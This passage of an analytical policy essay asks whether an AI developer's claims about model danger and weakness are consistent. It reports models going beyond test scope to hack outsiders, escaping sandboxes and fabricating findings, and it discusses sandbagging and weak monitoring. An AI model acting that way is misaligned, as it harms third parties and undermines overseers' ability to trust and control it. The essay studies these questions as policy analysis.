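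Anthropic's three statements each suited the company at the time. It cited unreliability as a reason to refuse a customer's terms, danger as a reason for governments to act, and safety as a reason to let a product back on the market. This is a problem even if all three statements are true, because true statements can still mislead. If a company can always find a description of its models that supports what it currently wants, legislators learn nothing from its warnings or its reassurances.

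### When two claims conflict

"Weak" and "dangerous" are not opposites. A drunk driver is both bad at driving and dangerous. To show that a developer has contradicted itself, a critic needs two claims that cannot both be true, and the claims must match in six respects:

- the ability (finding software flaws is a different skill from recognising a soldier);
- the model;
- the safeguards on it;
- the time;
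- the baseline, such as the internet alone or rival models;
- the standard of proof, since "we cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown it".

The table applies this test to one pair of claims from each case.

| Case | Modest claim | Alarming claim | What differs | Inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons, 2023 (Anthropic) | Models fill in some steps, unreliably | They may fill in all of them within two to three years | Time | No |
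| ChatGPT agent, 2025 (OpenAI) | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice | "High" capability | Standard of proof | No |
| California, 2023–24 (Anthropic) | Testing is too young for prescriptive laws | The law should make models pass tests | Only the date | Partly |
| DeepSeek, 2025 (Anthropic) | Today's models are not "literally dangerous" | DeepSeek's had no blocks on bioweapons questions | Ability in one, safeguards in the other | No |
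| Pentagon, 2026 (Anthropic) | AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons | AI is powerful enough for mass surveillance | Ability | No |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 (Anthropic) | It will look "quite dumb" within a year | It is too dangerous for general release | Time and baseline | No |
| Fable 5, 2026 (Anthropic) | Its risks are comparable to those of other models | Mythos-class models call for binding law | Safeguards | No, if the filters work |
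| Slowing AI, 2026 (Anthropic) | A faulty test set-up explains Claude's break-ins | A break-in by OpenAI's models is a reason to slow down | Model | Nearly |

In 2023, Amodei asked for a passing standard. By 2024, when California was considering a bill, he had become more cautious. The immaturity of the science of testing cannot explain the change, because the science was even younger in 2023. He may have changed his mind about what a law could usefully specify, or he may have found a real bill less attractive than a hypothetical one.

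The last pair comes from a dispute in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. One complaint concerns a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, which it later walked back, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Meanwhile, Amodei was citing a break-in by OpenAI's models as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

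Anthropic's explanation had some basis. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it access. A model that has good reason to think its targets are imaginary has not obviously chosen to harm anyone. Claude also did not have to break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did.

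But when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, it connected the model to the internet on purpose and asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A faulty set-up cannot explain this, so if such behaviour in OpenAI's models is evidence of misalignment, Anthropic needs a better explanation for the same behaviour in its own. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

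A skilful press officer could explain away a contradiction by pointing to a difference in any one of the test's six conditions. Readers can guard against this by asking whether the speaker made that difference clear at the time, and whether it is large enough to account for the gap between the claims. Amodei's essay of 10 June fails the first check because it did not separate Mythos-class models with safeguards from those without.

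### One success or no failures

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, which resolves much of the apparent contradiction about reliability. If independent attempts at an attack each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt therefore has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

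The same formula gives the chance that a weapon makes at least one mistake. If a weapon acts correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 uses. So a model can be a formidable hacking tool despite failing at most of what it tries, while even rare errors can make a model unacceptable as a weapon.

The gap between the two requirements is very wide. For a 95% chance of at least one success in ten tries, the attacker needs a success rate of only about 26%. For a 95% chance of no errors in 100 uses, the weapon has to act correctly 99.95% of the time. A system with a rate anywhere between those figures is good enough for the attacker and not good enough for the commander. (Hacking and targeting are different tasks, so no single model has one rate for both, but the requirements differ in this way whatever the rates are.)

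Tests of real models show the same mixture of strength and unreliability. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

Unreliability can protect people too. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it currently prevents an AI takeover. A takeover would presumably need many steps to go right in succession, and each additional step lowers the chance of success. Skorburg expects the gap to close. He contrasts AI agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which began on a few easy streets. By June 2026, the taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer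 injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, and nobody has a comparable record for a language model in a weapon.

### Where the arithmetic stops working

The 97% figure holds only if failures have little consequence, are independent of each other, and go unnoticed. If any one of these conditions is not met, the danger can be much lower.

First, detection limits how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. On each try, the attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding, a 35% chance of being caught and a 35% chance of being able to try again. The overall chance of success falls from 97% to about 46%, and attempts beyond the first few add little.

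It matters even more whether attempts succeed or fail independently of one another. A success rate of 30% could mean that each attempt has a 30% chance of success against any target, or that attempts always succeed against 30% of targets and never against the rest. In the second case, ten attempts on the same target are no more likely to succeed than one, though an attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can move on to another.

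Some cyberattacks come close to meeting all three assumptions. A program can repeat an attempt for the cost of the computing, many targets are poorly monitored, and the attacker usually learns immediately whether a break-in worked. This quick feedback also helps the model. METR (2026) observed in its June progress report that AI agents do best at work where progress is easy to check, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

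Work on pathogens fits the assumptions much less well. An attempt takes weeks and uses up materials, and a beginner may not recognise a failure or know what caused it. Someone with the time and supplies for two independent attempts at 30% each has a 51% chance of success. But if the first attempt fails because the model gave wrong advice, the second will probably fail for the same reason, so the overall chance stays close to 30%. Each attempt gives suppliers, colleagues or the police another opportunity to notice. Evidence that models are unreliable is therefore more reassuring in biology than in hacking, although a single success with a pathogen could do far more harm.

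### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a real case in which a model was both useful to attackers and unreliable. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considered Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers posed as security testers. Claude explored the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services.

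Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

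A handful of successful break-ins was enough to do harm. An attacker with just a 10% chance against each of 30 targets, again assuming independence, has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. The false information Claude made up wasted the attackers' time, but they could easily expose a false password by trying it. Such errors would be far more serious in a weapon, because the operator might not discover until after the strike that the model had made up a target.

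The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because it depends on how the work is measured. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude therefore accounted for 86% to 99% of the working time. But people chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting flaws, when to use stolen credentials and what data to take, so the campaign was much less autonomous when measured by decisions like these.

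PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described security specialists' doubts about Anthropic's report. The report gave them grounds for doubt, because it names no victims and gives no count of Claude's failed actions. It also omits the technical traces, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that would let other defenders search their own records for the same attackers. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, and a well-funded group might have achieved much the same with those tools and more staff.

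Anthropic's broadest conclusion was that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign doesn't show this, because Anthropic described the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic also cited its own evaluations, which had found cyber abilities doubling in six months. Those evaluations are better evidence of how the abilities were changing, and AISI's later results with Mythos Preview fit them.

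Yann LeCun attacked the motive behind the report. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to it by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. A year later, LeCun was still making the accusation, writing that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

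The report would be strange propaganda against open models, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model and its safeguards did not stop them in time to prevent the intrusions. The case does show one advantage of closed models, since Anthropic could ban the accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model could not do. Anthropic would also have had little reason to reveal that its model made things up if it was intent on exaggerating. LeCun had a better case for calling the evidence dubious, at least for the 80% to 90% figure, which no outsider could check.

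### Safety arguments that expire

Developers also cite a model's weakness as evidence that it is safe. A company can argue that a model would not try to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it lacks the ability. The last argument gets weaker as the model improves.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two chances stay the same, the risk is 2.5%, which is fifty times higher even though the company is no less careful.

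Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 makes an argument of this kind. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its precautions would probably stop much of the harm.

In October, METR assessed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic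 had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR therefore endorsed Anthropic's conclusion without accepting most of its argument. Quoting only the agreement makes the safeguards sound better than METR thought they were, while quoting only the criticism makes the models sound more dangerous. The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

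For a year, METR had relied on models' weakness when judging their risk. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were limited. By March 2026 its reasoning had shifted, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied on the fact that people had used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

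That is weaker support than it sounds, because Anthropic can only count the incidents it finds. In August it discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outsider's systems during a cyber test in January. This happened in testing, which is different from public use, but nobody knew about it when METR wrote its review.

Evidence about the models' limits also became harder to get. In June METR could not use its tasks to set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities, though it still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, and its best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated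 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

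Anthropic's reassurance in August and Amodei's warning in September are consistent, because the first was about existing models and the second was about what a swarm of AI agents could do in 6 to 12 months. But if Amodei is right, then by some point between March and September 2027 Anthropic will no longer be able to argue that its models are too weak to cause such harm, at least through cyberattacks. It would then need to show that its models would not try to cause such harm, or that it could stop them. METR found those parts of Anthropic's case inadequate.

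A developer that argues its model is safe because it is weak should therefore state which test result would end that argument. Anthropic's early-warning thresholds serve this purpose, but they would be more convincing if the company did not control when they change. The August report updated two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the changes, but anyone comparing two of its reports now has to check whether a different result reflects a change in the model or in the threshold.

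Outsiders often cannot check the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers could not follow how it had reached them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic problem is that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is therefore premature to talk about auditing them.

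### Evidence that can count both ways

Some critics suspect that no test result could count against regulation. When a model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation, advocates call it dangerous. When it fails, they say the danger has not arrived yet or the testers did not try hard enough. Both replies can be correct, because a success shows that the model has an ability, while a failure does not rule it out. But someone who becomes more worried whatever the result is not learning from the tests.

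Probability theory gives a precise rule. Before a test, a person's estimate of the danger must equal the average of the estimates that person would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(danger) = P(danger | positive) × P(positive) + P(danger | negative) × P(negative)

If a positive test result would raise someone's estimate of the danger, a negative result must lower it. Otherwise the average of their possible estimates after the test, weighted by likelihood, would be higher than their estimate before it, and they should have been more worried to begin with.

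Suppose a legislator sees a 30% chance that AI models will give amateurs serious help with biological weapons within two years. Researchers are about to run an uplift trial with a current model. The legislator thinks the trial has a 60% chance of finding clear uplift if models will give such help within two years, and a 20% chance if they won't. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. A positive result should raise the legislator's estimate to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 56%, and a negative one should lower it to 0.12 ÷ 0.68, or about 18%.

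The estimated probability of danger rises by 26 percentage points after a positive result but falls by only 12 after a negative one, because a negative result is more likely and the trial could easily miss the danger. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against the danger, but it is still evidence.

After a negative result, the legislator can honestly say "not yet" and still support some rules. If the result lowers the estimated chance of danger from 30% to 18%, a disclosure law that is justified above 10% is still justified, but a licensing scheme that needs 25% is not, at least until new evidence appears. The legislator breaks the rule by keeping the estimate at 30% or by still demanding the licensing scheme.

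An advocate who forecasts danger within two years, sees no sign of it and then forecasts danger within two more years with the same confidence has made a new claim that needs its own evidence. Amodei did not move his deadline this way when he warned about bioweapons. In 2023 he gave a window that ended in mid-2026. In February 2025 he said that models might become dangerous in this way later that year or the next, which is almost the same window.

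His argument for chip controls is weaker, because he could cite either a wide or a narrow gap between Chinese and US models to support it. The two results cannot both strengthen the case. Anyone making this argument needs to say which gap would weaken it, such as one that stayed narrow for years even though China had far fewer chips.

Under the rule, a test that cannot produce a positive result cannot provide reassurance either. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the score that would have indicated significant additional risk may have been above 100%. If so, the model's failure to reach that score was no evidence about whether it posed that risk. The rule also applies when testers suspect a model of deliberately underperforming. If they treat a surprisingly low score as a sign that the model is hiding its ability, a normal score must make them less suspicious.

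In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) rejects the idea that governments should wait for clear proof of harm, and repeats the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The saying is true only if nobody has looked properly, because a search that would probably have found the danger, and didn't, is evidence that the danger is absent. Her policy conclusion still holds. She favours rules about process, such as registering models and documenting risks, over limits on what companies may produce. These rules mainly serve to collect evidence, so uncertainty is a reason to adopt them. A long series of well-designed negative results would weaken the case for them too, because less would be left to find out.

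Developers can best protect against abuse by stating in advance what would change their minds. Anthropic did part of this in 2025, when it published cut-offs for its planning trial and said it might lift the stronger safeguards on Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A fuller commitment would name the test, the number of participants, the result that would matter and the policy that would change. For example, a developer could promise to stop citing help for novices as a reason for licensing if the whole 95% interval for uplift fell below 1.5-fold in a large laboratory trial with current models. The trial with 153 novices would not have met this condition, because its interval for a typical task reached 2.62. The developer would also have to publish reassuring results as readily as alarming ones, because readers cannot apply the rule to tests they don't know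 about.

Critics of the developers should do the same. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed incidents with rogue AI agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their models. That explanation fits the four cases in which a faulty set-up had connected Claude to the internet. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. If every escape proves only that the sandbox leaked, no escape can count as evidence about the model. LeCun could avoid this problem by saying how secure a sandbox must be for him to take a model's escape from it seriously.
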